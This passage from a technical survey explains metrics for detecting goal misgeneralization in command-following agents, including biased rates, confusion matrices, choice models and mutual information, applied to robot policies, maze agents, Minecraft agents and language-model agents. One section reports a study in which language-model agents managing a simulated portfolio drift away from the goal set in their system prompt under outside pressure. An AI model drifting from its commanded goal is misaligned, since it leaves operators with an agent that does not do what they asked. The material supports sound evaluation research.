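- CF-Object (10 tasks) asks for a different object from the one in the training task.
- CF-Long (10 tasks) asks for longer tasks with new targets.
- CF-OOD (15 tasks) asks for objects that never appeared in fine-tuning.

Each policy attempts each task 50 times. The contact rate, which Fang and colleagues call "grounding", is the share of episodes in which the gripper touches the target object. The success rate is the share in which the robot completes the task. Each rate has two versions, one for the commanded task ("faithful") and one for the scene's training task ("biased"). The table shows averages over the four suites, in percent.

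| Policy | Faithful contact | Biased contact | Faithful success | Biased success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 83.6 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 63.0 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 65.6 | 13.2 | 60.9 |
| X-VLA | 37.3 | 56.1 | 13.8 | 39.3 |

The biased column shows that OpenVLA-OFT completed the training task instead of the commanded one in more than three quarters of the episodes, so its low faithful success rate doesn't mean it was incapable of completing tasks. π0.5 and X-VLA, a smaller VLA, have almost equal faithful success rates, but π0.5 completed the training task much more often.

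Results differ widely between the suites behind these averages. On CF-Long, X-VLA completed the commanded task in 47.6% of episodes and the training task in 9.1%. On CF-Object, it never completed the commanded task but completed the training task in 50.2% of episodes. Evaluators should therefore report the biased rate for each suite.

### Why contact rates can add up to more than 100%

On CF-Long, π0.5 touched the commanded target in 51.6% of episodes and the training task's target in 58.4%. These rates add up to 110% because an episode counts toward both if the gripper touches both targets. At least 10% of the episodes must have counted twice. Some of this overlap could also come from objects that both tasks use, since a single touch would then count for both.

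Contact counts whenever it occurs, so a robot that brushes against the commanded object on its way to the training object gets credit for both. Recording only the first object touched would prevent this double counting, as Brown and Young did by recording the first object each maze agent reached. An advantage of contact over success is that it can show which object a robot chose even if the robot then drops it.

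Success rates can also overlap when one task contains the other. In one of Fang and colleagues' real-robot tests, the training task was to put an apple on a tray and then a banana. When the instruction mentioned only the apple, π0.5 put both on the tray in eight of ten trials. A check only for an apple on the tray would count all eight as successes, so the condition for the shorter task must also require the banana to stay off the tray. When instructed to place the banana first, the robot kept to the training order in four of ten trials. The tray looks the same at the end in either order, so the evaluator needs a record of when each object arrived.

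### Taking away the training object

Fang and colleagues removed the training task's object from the CF-Spatial scenes and gave the same instructions again, which helps to show whether the robots could have done what they were told. Average success over three policies rose from 20% to 40%, and average contact with the commanded object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%.

| Policy | Faithful success, training object present | Biased success, training object present | Faithful success, training object removed |
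| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1.1% | 80.7% | 14.4% |
| π0 | 34.4% | 19.1% | 51.1% |
| π0.5 | 24.4% | 56.9% | 54.4% |

The effect of removing the object differs greatly between policies. If every extra success came from an episode that would otherwise have gone to the training task, removing the object turned about 87% of π0's biased episodes into successes, 53% of π0.5's and 16% of OpenVLA-OFT's. It therefore seems that OpenVLA-OFT usually went to its default and would usually have failed at the commanded task even without that default, so many of its failures may not count as goal misgeneralization under Shah and colleagues' definition.

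Part of the improvement may have another cause, because removing any object leaves the robot with fewer things to confuse with the target or bump into. Removing a different object from the same scenes would show how much of the gain comes from this. However, π0.5's grasp locations do support the idea of a default. Across 50 trials with the training instruction, its grasps clustered tightly around the training object. With altered instructions they spread over both the commanded object and the training object, and with no instruction they again centred mainly on the training object.

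### A lower biased rate can mean a clumsier robot

A fall in the biased rate isn't always an improvement, since an agent that never moves has a biased rate of 0%. Fang and colleagues tested their method of exaggerating the effect of the instruction on the robot's actions. With the version that needs no extra training, π0's biased success fell from 45.0% to 27.6%, but faithful success stayed at 9.6% and biased contact fell only from 63.0% to 59.3%. The robot still touched the training object nearly as often and had mostly become worse at finishing the training task.

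The results for π0.5 with a separately trained command-blind policy are more convincing. Biased success fell from 60.9% to 36.2%, biased contact fell from 65.6% to 52.2%, and faithful success rose from 13.2% to 21.7%. Clumsier movement probably still explains some of the fall in biased success, but the robot also followed its instructions more often.

### Counting every wrong task

Another limitation of the biased rate is that it counts only one wrong task. In another of Fang and colleagues' real-robot tests, identical corn cans stood on a table, on a plate and in a bowl, and most of the training demonstrations used the can on the table. When told to take the can from the bowl, π0.5 went for the one on the plate in five of ten trials. When told to take the can from the plate, it went for the one in the bowl in two of ten. It never went for the can on the table. The biased rate for these two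 commands is therefore 0%, even though the robot chose the wrong can in seven of 20 trials.

Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, a simulated benchmark for robot arms, count a wrong task whether or not it was the default. For each scene, they list the feasible tasks that involve the distractors, the objects that the command doesn't ask for. If the robot fails at the commanded task, software checks whether it completed one of these distractor tasks. The language following rate is

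L = S / (S + D),

where S is the success rate and D is the share of episodes in which the robot failed at the commanded task but completed a distractor task. Because D includes only failed episodes, S and D can't add up to more than 100%. A robot that completes a distractor task first and the commanded task afterwards counts as a success.

The test scenes are designed so that a robot can't guess its task from the images. Each demonstration and test has its own layout and set of distractors, and each scene contains several familiar pairs of objects and destinations. To check whether instructions mattered, Wilcox and colleagues reran π0.5 with instructions picked at random from the benchmark. Its success rate dropped sharply, and the robot succeeded only when it happened to guess the right task.

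The single-arm policies were fine-tuned on 7,000 demonstrations of 70 tasks. On these tasks, with new sets of distractors, π0.5 succeeded in 62.8% of episodes and had a language following rate of 87.6%. On tasks with object categories that weren't in the training set, its success rate was 26.4% and its language following rate was 44.1%.

Rearranging the formula gives the rate of distractor completions:

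D = S(1 − L) / L.

For the familiar tasks, D is 62.8 × 0.124 / 0.876, or about 9%. For the unseen categories, it is 26.4 × 0.559 / 0.441, or about 33%. The next table applies the same calculation to other results, assuming that S and L both come from pooling all the episodes in a suite. If L is instead an average of separate ratios for each task, the last two columns are only approximate.

| Policy and tasks | Success rate | L | Implied distractor completions | Implied episodes with neither |
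| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0.5, one arm, familiar | 62.8% | 87.6% | 9% | 28% |
| π0.5, one arm, unseen categories | 26.4% | 44.1% | 33% | 40% |
| π0.5, two arms, familiar | 68.7% | 92.9% | 5% | 26% |
| π0.5, two arms, unseen categories | 18.6% | 28.7% | 46% | 35% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol, two arms, familiar | 41.2% | 73.2% | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol, two arms, unseen categories | 52.4% | 79.5% | 14% | 34% |
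| Diffusion policy, one arm, familiar | 1.6% | 18.9% | 7% | 92% |

With one arm, π0.5's success rate fell by about 36 points on unseen categories. The share of episodes in which it completed a distractor task rose by about 25 points, and the share in which it completed neither kind of task rose by about 12. With two arms, it completed a distractor task more than twice as often as the commanded one. The success rate of 18.6% does not show that the robot completed some task in nearly two thirds of the episodes.

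GPT-6.1-Sol, a general-purpose language model, controlled the arms through tool calls and wasn't trained on the benchmark's demonstrations. "Familiar" and "unseen" therefore describe the other policies' training, and GPT-6.1-Sol's language following rate was slightly higher on the unseen categories. This is consistent with π0.5 drifting towards tasks from its fine-tuning. But L is also compatible with GPT-6.1-Sol being better at recognising objects, since a robot that doesn't know what the commanded object looks like could pick up a familiar one without having a fixed default.

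### What the language following rate leaves out

The diffusion policy, which Wilcox and colleagues trained from scratch, shows why it helps to divide by all completions. It completed a distractor task in about 7% of episodes, slightly less often than π0.5 did on the same tasks. That rate was low because the policy rarely completed any task. Most of its few completions were of the wrong task, so its L was only 18.9%.

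The same division discards the 92% of episodes in which the robot completed neither kind of task. Wilcox and colleagues call these episodes ambiguous because the robot may have misunderstood the command, failed to carry it out, or both. They also note that L doesn't reflect partial completion or a correct attempt that fails during execution. The share of episodes with no completion is therefore worth reporting alongside L.

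L also depends on how difficult the commanded task is compared with the distractor tasks. Suppose a robot tries to grasp the commanded object in 80 of 100 episodes but succeeds in only 20 of those 80 because the object is hard to grip. In the other 20 episodes, it tries to grasp an easy distractor and always succeeds. Then L is 20 / (20 + 20) = 50%, although the robot chose correctly 80% of the time. This could have affected the tests with unseen categories, where the commanded objects were new and some distractors were familiar. Counting which object the gripper touched first would help separate choice from skill.

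A robot that picks at random among k feasible tasks and is equally good at all of them has an L of 1/k, so evaluators should compare L with 1/k.

### Proxy return

In reinforcement learning, an evaluator can grade the agent with a second reward function that rewards reaching the suspected default goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this for the mice in their mazes, but never used the second reward in training. Their proxy return is the average reward the mouse would have earned if the proxy (default) goal had been the real one.

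In the maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, the proxy reward was 1 for the mouse's first visit to the corner. In the maze with a dish, it was 1 for reaching the dish. A third maze, with keys and chests, had no simple proxy reward, so the reported measure was the average number of keys the mouse carried. The test levels had only three chests, so a mouse carrying more than three keys was probably collecting them for their own sake.

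They tested each agent on 256 levels in which the proxy and true goals mostly called for different behaviour. The proxy return rose as the true return fell. The agents also did well on levels where the two goals agreed, so their low true return came mainly from pursuing the proxy goal and much less from an inability to navigate. Proxy return is similar to the biased rate, but it can also measure goals that an agent can partly achieve, if the evaluator can write a suitable reward.

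The rules of the maze affect how to read the result. In the dish maze, the episode ends when the mouse reaches either the dish or the cheese, so it can't earn both rewards if they are in different places. In the corner maze, the episode continues after the mouse visits the corner. A mouse that passes through the corner on its way to the cheese earns both rewards, so the two returns can add up to more than 1, as the contact rates did. Walls cut off the cheese in some test levels, so the best agents' scores on the test levels are a better guide to the achievable maximum than a perfect score is.

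### Goal-drift scores for language-model agents

A language-model agent often gets its goal once, in a system prompt, and then works for a long time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured how far such agents moved away from that goal. The agents managed a simulated stock portfolio and had to choose between two goals, maximising profit and minimising the companies' carbon emissions. One was the commanded goal, and emails and news articles pushed the agent towards the other without directly telling it to switch.

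Their score for drift through actions is

GD_actions = max(0, φ_b − φ_e).

Here φ_e is the share of the available budget that the agent invests in stocks suited to the commanded goal, and φ_b is the same share in a baseline run without pressure. If the agent invests 80% in such stocks in the baseline run and 60% under pressure, its score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

In a second experiment, the agents had to pursue profit for a while and then return to the commanded goal of cutting emissions. An agent could drift here by failing to sell the stocks it had bought earlier. The score for drift through inaction is

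GD_inaction = max(0, ψ_e − ψ_b),

where ψ_e and ψ_b are the shares of the final portfolio held in stocks suited to the temporary goal, in the test run and the baseline run.

Four models from 2024 were tested. With a prompt that simply stated the goal, agents under pressure had action scores from 0.51 to 0.93 when the commanded goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was emissions. A more emphatic prompt reduced drift significantly for every model. In the switching experiment without outside pressure, Claude 3.5 Haiku had action scores near 0, but its inaction scores were higher when the temporary phase was longer. After that phase, it bought the right stocks but kept too many of the old ones, which the action score alone would not have shown.

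Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an action score of 0 in all 240 of its switching runs, so Arike and colleagues consider the test too easy for comparing later models. Understanding how the scores work is still useful, partly because they can mislead in three ways.

The baseline run uses the same agent with the same command, so an agent that ignores its command from the start can still show no drift. If it puts 10% of its budget into low-emission stocks in both runs, its action score is 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, even though it has a strong default.

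The action score also doesn't distinguish money left uninvested from money spent on stocks that suit the competing goal, since both lower φ_e equally. Arike and colleagues count both as drift because they repeatedly reminded the agents to invest, but only buying those stocks is evidence that the agent pursued the competing goal. Reporting the share invested in them would separate the two cases, as the biased rate does for robots.

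A small positive score may be noise, because negative differences are set to 0 before averaging over the 20 pairs of runs. If chance alone put ten test runs 0.1 above their baselines and ten 0.1 below, the average difference would be 0, but the average score would be 0.05.

The switching experiment also suggests that an agent can acquire a default goal during an episode. When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with meaningless text of the same length, most drift scores were much lower. They suspect that agents continue the pattern of their earlier actions, but call the evidence only suggestive. In long tasks, the likely default may be whatever the agent has just been doing, and researchers may not be able to identify it from the training data alone.

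### Three policies with the same success rate

An invented example shows why an evaluator needs both the biased rate and the language following rate. The evaluator tests three policies, P, Q and R, on four held-out goals, H1 to H4, commanding each goal in 100 episodes per policy. The environment also contains D, a default goal from training. H1 and H2 look alike, and so do H3 and H4. The table shows what happens in the 100 episodes for any one command.

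| Outcome | P | Q | R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaches the commanded goal | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Reaches the default goal D | 60 | 2 | 4 |
| Reaches the commanded goal's look-alike | 0 | 1 | 50 |
| Reaches either of the other two held-out goals | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Reaches nothing | 15 | 70 | 15 |
| Success rate | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Language following rate | 29% | 83% | 29% |
| Biased rate | 60% | 2% | 4% |

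The language following rate is 25/85 for P, 25/30 for Q and 25/85 for R. Q's rate is higher because Q usually completes the right task when it completes any. The metric doesn't distinguish P from R because it counts all wrong goals the same way.

The biased rate identifies P as the policy with a default goal. R reaches a wrong goal in 60% of episodes, the same share as P, but its biased rate is low and nearly equal to Q's. An evaluator who relied on the biased rate might therefore conclude that R follows commands about as well as Q.

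P probably needs training in which D is a less common command. R responds to its command but confuses similar goals, so it may need examples that contrast H1 with H2 and H3 with H4. Q mostly fails to reach any goal, which suggests a lack of skill, but it could still be setting out for D and stopping short in many of its 70 empty episodes. Neither rate counts such attempts, so the evaluator would have to look at the paths to find them.

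With the success rate S, the language following rate L and the biased rate B, an evaluator can also work out how often the agent reaches a wrong goal other than the default:

other wrong goals = S(1 − L) / L − B.

This gives 0% for P, 3% for Q and 56% for R. The formula works only if each episode counts for at most one goal. These rates can't show that R's errors are concentrated on look-alikes, because a policy that spread the same 56 errors evenly over the three other held-out goals would have the same success rate, language following rate and biased rate.

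## Confusion matrices between commanded and reached goals

A confusion matrix is a table with a row for each commanded goal and a column for each reached goal, and each cell counts the episodes with that combination. It shows details that the biased rate and the language following rate omit. The invented policies P, Q and R all succeed in 25% of episodes, and P and R also have the same language following rate, but their matrices differ greatly.

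### Building the matrix

Each episode adds one to the cell in the row of the commanded goal and the column of the goal whose condition holds when the episode ends. When one task contains another, both conditions can hold at once, so the evaluator needs a rule for choosing between them.

The rows should cover training goals as well as held-out ones, to show what the agent does when a suspected default is the commanded goal. The columns should cover every way an episode can end, with one for episodes that reach nothing and one for each recurring end point that isn't on the list of goals. The CoinRun agents that Langosco and colleagues trained ran to the end of the level, so a matrix with columns only for coin positions would have missed their default. An evaluator can find such end points by pooling the final states from all commands and grouping those that lie within a success radius of each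 other.

In the corridor, the short-stopper never reaches a goal, so with a single "nothing" column its rows are the same for every command, as they are for an agent that never moves. With separate columns for +7.2 m, +3.6 m and −6 m, the short-stopper's rows differ because it stops at a different point for each command.

The next table gives the matrices for P and R, with 100 episodes per command. H1 looks like H2, and H3 looks like H4. P's matrix also has a row for D, its default goal.

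| Policy and command | H1 | H2 | H3 | H4 | D | Nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P, H1 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 15 |
| P, H2 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 15 |
| P, H3 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 60 | 15 |
| P, H4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 60 | 15 |
| P, D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 88 | 8 |
| R, H1 | 25 | 50 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 15 |
| R, H2 | 50 | 25 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 15 |
| R, H3 | 3 | 3 | 25 | 50 | 4 | 15 |
| R, H4 | 3 | 3 | 50 | 25 | 4 | 15 |

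P's D column has high counts whatever the command, which indicates that D is a default goal. R's largest cells come in symmetric pairs. For example, it goes to H2 when told H1 as often as it goes to H1 when told H2, which suggests that the paired goals look alike. Q's matrix would have 25 episodes in each diagonal cell, 70 in each "nothing" cell and only one or two in any other cell, which are probably noise.

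The matrix should be read across the rows, because a column shows what the command was when the agent ended at a particular goal. P ended at H1 in 26 episodes, and H1 was the command in 25 of them. A matrix that gives each cell as a share of its column would therefore make P look highly obedient on the held-out goals.

A column can also be full because its goal is easy to reach by accident, even if the agent has no preference for it. Adding a row of episodes run without a command shows how often each outcome occurs anyway.

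### An early matrix from Minecraft

In *STEVE-1*, Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023) built a confusion matrix for 11 Minecraft commands. They made their agent, also called STEVE-1, by further training VPT, a model that imitates human play, to follow short instructions. Each goal was something a player can do within two and a half minutes, such as chopping a tree, collecting seeds or swimming. In the main version of the matrix, each command was a 16-frame video clip of the task.

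An evaluation of STEVE-1 scored each pairing of a command and a goal with MineCLIP, a model that represents videos and text as vectors, with similar content close together. The score was the smallest distance at any point in the episode between the agent's play and the goal's video clip. STEVE-1 came closest to each goal under the matching command, except that it mixed up digging with getting dirt, and swimming with going underwater.

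Lifshitz and colleagues then watched the same videos and recorded how often the agent achieved each goal. This second matrix had three exceptions: the agent broke wood more than leaves, explored more than it swam, and swam more than it went underwater. Only the confusion between swimming and going underwater appears in both lists. A learned distance and human judgement can therefore identify different confusions, though the human judgements were also subjective.

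Some of these confusions may not be errors. An agent that digs a hole usually gets dirt, so it can achieve both goals in one episode. The preference for exploring over swimming more likely reflects a default, because Lifshitz and colleagues describe running around and exploring as VPT's default behaviour. They also found that the policy often acted as it had learned to in pretraining instead of following its command.

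To reduce this, they exaggerated the difference between the agent's outputs with and without the command, as Fang and colleagues later did with robots. With this change, STEVE-1 collected 23 times as many seeds, 15 times as much wood and 7.5 times as much dirt, but travelled only 1.7 times as far. The small gain in distance makes sense if the agent was already exploring without being told to.

When given commands unrelated to a particular item, STEVE-1 gathered less of that item than VPT did when running without a command. So the commands seem to have suppressed some of the usual behaviour as well as encouraging the requested behaviour. A success rate would not show this suppression.

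### Why the better robot shows more confusions

Wilcox and colleagues published matrices for π0.5 and the diffusion policy they trained from scratch, both on their simulated robot benchmark. The rows are the objects the robot was supposed to pick up, and the columns are the objects it picked up when it completed a wrong task.

π0.5 succeeds far more often than the diffusion policy, yet it shows more confusions. Wilcox and colleagues attribute this to its greater skill at grasping and placing. When π0.5 goes for the wrong object, it is likely to finish the wrong task, and the episode enters the matrix. A clumsier policy that makes the same choice often finishes nothing, which leaves no trace.

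The gap is small on familiar tasks but wide on unseen object categories, where the published success and language following rates imply that the diffusion policy completed a wrong task in about 5% of episodes and π0.5 did so in a third.

The number of confusions is therefore a poor way to compare how well two policies follow commands. π0.5 scores much higher on the language following rate, which divides by the number of completed tasks.

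The two policies also make different errors. π0.5's confusions are concentrated in a few cells, and it often picks up an apple when told to get a tomato or a peach. The diffusion policy's confusions are spread more evenly. Wilcox and colleagues conclude that π0.5 generally tries to select the right object but is misled by appearance, whereas the diffusion policy grabs objects more or less at random. Their claim about the diffusion policy may be a little too strong, because both policies often pick up an apple instead of a tomato.

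π0.5 might also choose apples by default, rather than because they look like the commanded object. The training tasks give some evidence against this. Only one of the 70 tasks involves picking up an apple, while four involve tomatoes and four involve peaches, with 100 demonstrations of each task. If π0.5 had learned to prefer common targets, it should have made the opposite mistake. However, it had been pretrained on other robot data, where apples may have been more common.

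Three features of these matrices limit what they can show:

- They leave out successes. On the four familiar tomato tasks, π0.5 failed in only 20 of 200 episodes, so it can't have taken an apple for a tomato more than 20 times there.
- They keep only the objects involved in each policy's 15 largest entries. This helps with readability but removes much of the scatter.
- The cells are not adjusted for which objects were present, and a robot can pick up an apple only if there is one. It would be better to divide each cell by the number of episodes in which both objects were in the scene.

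### Separating bias from resemblance

An agent might go to D because it prefers D, or because it can't tell D from the commanded goal. The Luce-Shepard choice model, which psychologists have used to analyse how people confuse letters and sounds, separates these explanations. Among episodes that reach some goal, it gives the probability of reaching goal j under command i as

p(j | i) = bⱼ sᵢⱼ / Σₖ bₖ sᵢₖ.

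Here bⱼ is the agent's bias toward goal j whatever the command, and it is large for a default goal. The similarity between goals i and j is sᵢⱼ, which is large for goals that look alike. Similarity is the same in both directions and equals 1 when i = j.

For two goals, the evaluator can solve for both quantities from four cells. If nᵢⱼ is the number of episodes with command i that reached goal j, then

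sᵢⱼ = √[(nᵢⱼ · nⱼᵢ) / (nᵢᵢ · nⱼⱼ)]

bⱼ / bᵢ = √[(nᵢⱼ · nⱼⱼ) / (nᵢᵢ · nⱼᵢ)].

For P, with H1 as i and D as j, the similarity is √[(60 × 1) / (25 × 88)] = 0.17, and the bias is √[(60 × 88) / (25 × 1)] = 14.5 to 1 toward D. Of the episodes under command H1 that reached either H1 or D, P went to D in 71%. With the same similarity and no bias, it would have done so in only 14%, so its drift comes mainly from a preference for D.

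This calculation needs the row for command D. Without it, the 60 episodes that went to D under command H1 could reflect any combination of bias and resemblance. The estimate also depends heavily on the rarest outcome, the single episode in which P went to H1 under command D. Two such episodes would reduce the bias to 10.3, and none would make it infinite. Pooling the four held-out goals gives four such episodes. Allowing only for chance in that count, the bias could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 28, and even the low end indicates a strong default.

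For R's look-alikes, the biases are equal and the similarity is √[(50 × 50) / (25 × 25)] = 2. A goal can't resemble another goal more than it resembles itself, so a similarity above 1 means that resemblance alone can't explain the errors. If R couldn't tell H1 from H2, it would go to each equally often, and the similarity would be 1. R seems more likely to have learned the two commands the wrong way round. Giving it the opposite command in each pair would double its success rate to 50%.

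The model also can't distinguish a goal the agent prefers from one that is easy to complete, such as the easy distractor that lowered the language following rate, because both get a larger b. Nor can it describe errors that run in a circle, such as going to H2 when told H1, to H3 when told H2 and to H1 when told H3. If every command has the same number of episodes, then under the model the product of the counts for these three errors should be about the same as the product for the three reverse errors. The evaluator can check this before trusting the estimates.

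### How much the outcome depends on the command

A single number for how much the outcome depends on the command is their mutual information:

I(G; O) = Σ p(g, o) log₂ [p(g, o) / (p(g) p(o))],

where G is the commanded goal, O is the column in which the episode ends, and the sum covers all the cells. It measures how much the outcome reveals about the command. With four equally frequent commands, the maximum is log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

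A quarter of P's episodes under held-out commands end at a held-out goal. That goal identifies the command, so each of these episodes provides 2 bits. The other episodes end at D or reach no goal, and each outcome is equally common under all four commands, so they provide no information. The average is 0.25 × 2 = 0.50 bits.

| Policy | Success rate | Information, all episodes | Information, episodes that reached a goal |
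| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 25% | 0.50 bits | 0.59 bits |
| Q | 25% | 0.37 bits | 1.25 bits |
| R | 25% | 0.56 bits | 0.66 bits |

Q scores lowest over all episodes because 70% of its episodes reach no goal. Among episodes that reach a goal, it scores highest by a wide margin. As with the language following rate, it helps to report this second score alongside the share of episodes that reach no goal.

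An advantage of mutual information over distance reduction is that an agent that ignores its command scores 0 wherever the tester places the goals. But mutual information measures only how much the goal reached depends on the goal commanded, so it can't replace the success rate. A policy that always went to H2 when told H1 and to H1 when told H2, and swapped H3 and H4 in the same way, would score the full 2 bits without a single success.

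Small samples inflate the score, because random differences between rows look like information. For a table with r rows, c columns and N episodes in total, the average inflation for an agent that ignores the command is roughly (r − 1)(c − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits. With four commands, six outcomes and 20 episodes per command, that is about 0.14 bits. The evaluator can also estimate the inflation by shuffling the commands among the episodes many times and recalculating the score each time.

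The choice of columns also affects the score. With three equally frequent commands in the corridor and a separate column for each end point, the default-seeker scores 0 bits, the nearest-familiar agent 0.918 and the short-stopper 1.585, which is the maximum for three commands. If all end points that aren't goals shared a single column, the short-stopper would score 0.

### Information in single actions

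Zhou and colleagues studied I(A; G | S), which concerns the next action rather than the final outcome. For an agent that always starts in the same place and acts only on its current state and command, the information the outcome carries about the command can't exceed the sum of the information its actions carry.

The corridor agents show how that information can be spread across actions. The nearest-familiar agent needs its command only at the start, to choose left or right. This choice carries 0.918 bits, and later actions add nothing because the agent's position already reveals which way it chose. The short-stopper makes the same choice and, if it went right, a second one at +3.6 m, where it stops for B but continues for A. The second choice carries 1 bit but arises under only two of the three commands, so it adds 0.667 bits on average, for a total of 1.585. An agent can therefore seem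 almost unaffected by the command when all its actions are averaged, even if it uses the command perfectly at the one point where it matters.

Zhou and colleagues also derived a limit on how far a trained policy can differ from one that ignores the command. For a common type of reinforcement learning update, the average squared difference is at most the sum of two terms. One depends on how strongly the learned values distinguish between the available actions, and the other is the action-goal information in the training data. Both tend to shrink as the training goals get further away. The limit for imitation learning has only the information term, which may explain why distant goals harmed it more.

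Because action-goal information is difficult to measure in a trained network, Zhou and colleagues instead used input Jacobians, which measure how much the action changes when an input changes slightly. Training on more distant goals reduced the policies' sensitivity to the goal relative to the current state, even when the goal at test time was nearby. Adding unrelated goals to the training data had a similar effect.

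They caution that this sensitivity is not an estimate of the information. For example, small changes to commands A, B or C would not affect the nearest-familiar agent's actions. By this measure it looks like the default-seeker, although it clearly uses its command.

Sensitivity to the goal does seem to affect performance. Zhou and colleagues trained a policy to copy how a policy trained on nearby goals responded to changes in the state, which also made it more sensitive to the goal. In an environment with three cubes, average success rose from 4% to 30%, and success at moving a single cube with the other two as distractors rose from 18% to 74%. They suspected that policies with low goal sensitivity might be more easily affected by irrelevant objects. A matrix of commanded and moved cubes would test this directly, since a success rate doesn't show which cube the robot moved.

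### Following every start to its end

The matrices so far depend on where the tester starts the agent. Dash avoided this dependence by following the path from every starting cell in a small grid. Under a fixed command g, each cell s has exactly one next cell, f_g(s). Drawing an arrow from each cell to its next cell gives a functional graph. The cell or loop where a path ends is an attractor, and the cells that lead to it form its basin.

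The basins for one command work like a row of a confusion matrix, with start cells in place of episodes. Dash summarised each row with four measures:

- The goal basin is the share of cells that lead to the commanded goal.
- The largest competing basin is the biggest share that leads to any other attractor.
- Fragmentation is 1 − Σ p², where p is each basin's share of the cells. It is 0 for a single basin and 0.5 for two equal ones.
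- Local goal support is the share of cells next to the goal from which the agent's next step is onto the goal.

Local goal support takes little compute to calculate because it needs only a few cells. If it is 0, the agent can't reach the goal from anywhere else, since every path to the goal has to pass through a neighbouring cell. In the main 8×8 setting, Dash predicted that an agent would reach a goal from fewer than a quarter of the starts whenever local support was 0.5 or less. This prediction was correct for 92.1% of the goals it flagged, and it flagged 92.9% of the goals with such low success. High local support doesn't guarantee success, because paths from further away may never get near the goal.

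The next table covers 7,760 pairs of trained agent and commanded goal, from five settings that differ in training method, grid size and the presence of walls.

| Type of graph | Share of graphs | Mean success | Mean largest competing basin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal-dominant | 17.4% | 94.4% | 3.7% |
| Partial or contested | 4.0% | 55.4% | 39.2% |
| Competitor-dominated | 54.1% | 7.3% | 73.3% |
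| Fragmented | 24.5% | 24.4% | 32.6% |

In more than half of the graphs, a single wrong attractor captured at least half of the grid. Nearby goals could produce very different results. One agent reached the goal at (3,4) from every start, but when commanded to reach (4,3), it ended up in a loop elsewhere in the grid from most starts.

This classification considers one command at a time, so it can't show whether the same attractor keeps appearing, as a default goal would.

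The agents in these grids could only move up, down, left or right, so they stayed in place only when they walked into a wall. An agent drawn to a cell in the middle of an open grid can't stop there and may instead step back and forth beside it. If an agent makes short loops around the same cell under many commands, that cell could therefore be its default goal, even though each loop looks like a failure to reach any goal.

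Another difficulty is that Dash ends every path when it reaches the commanded goal, which is a form of any-time success. Suppose the corridor has 25 cells from −12 to +12 m, and the default-seeker heads for D from every cell. Under command B, it passes through B from 18 of the 24 other cells. Counting B itself, the goal basin is 19 of 25 cells, or 76%, just above the 75% that Dash requires for a goal-dominant graph. Under command A, every start except A itself leads to D. The same agent therefore looks successful for one goal and competitor-dominated for another, although it ignores both commands. For agents that can stop, letting the path continue past the commanded goal would fix this.

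### Plotting end points against commands

When goals are positions on a continuous scale, the evaluator can plot where the agent stopped against the commanded position. An agent that always reaches it would produce points on the line y = x, and one that ignores the command would produce a flat line.

For the three held-out goals in the corridor, the best-fitting lines have slopes of 0 for the default-seeker, 0.88 for the nearest-familiar agent and 0.60 for the short-stopper. The slope reveals the default-seeker's failure, but it makes the nearest-familiar agent appear to follow commands more closely than the short-stopper. The quality of the fit is little help in detecting this problem, because the line accounts for 93% of the variation in the nearest-familiar agent's stopping points.

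The slope would still be misleading with more commands. If they were spread evenly from −12 to +12 m, the nearest-familiar agent's slope would be about 1.12, much closer to 1 than the short-stopper's. But a plot would make the problem obvious, because the nearest-familiar agent's points would all lie on two flat steps, at −8 m and +10 m, with a jump at a command of +1 m. The short-stopper's points would form a continuous line. So the evaluator should look for clusters of stopping points before fitting a line.

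For goals in two dimensions, it is easier to draw an arrow from each commanded position to where the agent stopped than to build a confusion matrix. Arrows that converge on one point from all over the map indicate that the agent has a default goal. Arrows that converge on several points, each from nearby commanded positions, indicate that the agent goes to the nearest familiar place. If the agent tends to stop short, the arrows all point back toward the start.

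### How many episodes each cell needs

A confusion matrix splits the test episodes among many cells, so an empty cell is weak evidence that the agent never reaches that goal under that command. If the agent never goes to D in 20 episodes under one command, its true rate of going there could still be about 14%, because at that rate there is about a 5% chance (0.86²⁰) of seeing no such episode. Lowering this upper limit to 5% would take 59 episodes without a visit to D, and lowering it to 1% would take 299.

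Adding up a column pools the episodes from all commands. With ten commands and 20 episodes each, an empty D column limits the average rate of reaching D across commands to about 1.5%. The rate under one particular command could be higher, since each command has only 20 episodes.

Large counts can also appear by chance. Suppose an agent with 11 possible goals always goes to a randomly chosen wrong one. With 20 episodes per command, the 110 cells for wrong goals will average two episodes each, but about one of them will have six or more. Someone who looked only at the largest counts could easily mistake this for a confusion between two goals. The tester should run new episodes for that command before concluding that the confusion is real.

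These calculations assume the episodes are independent. A deterministic policy does the same thing from the same start, so 20 repeats in a simulator without randomness count as one observation. The starts therefore have to vary, and a claim about a training method also requires several trained agents. Dash trained 20 agents in the same way, and their success differed so widely that a reader could have learned little about the others from one agent's matrix.
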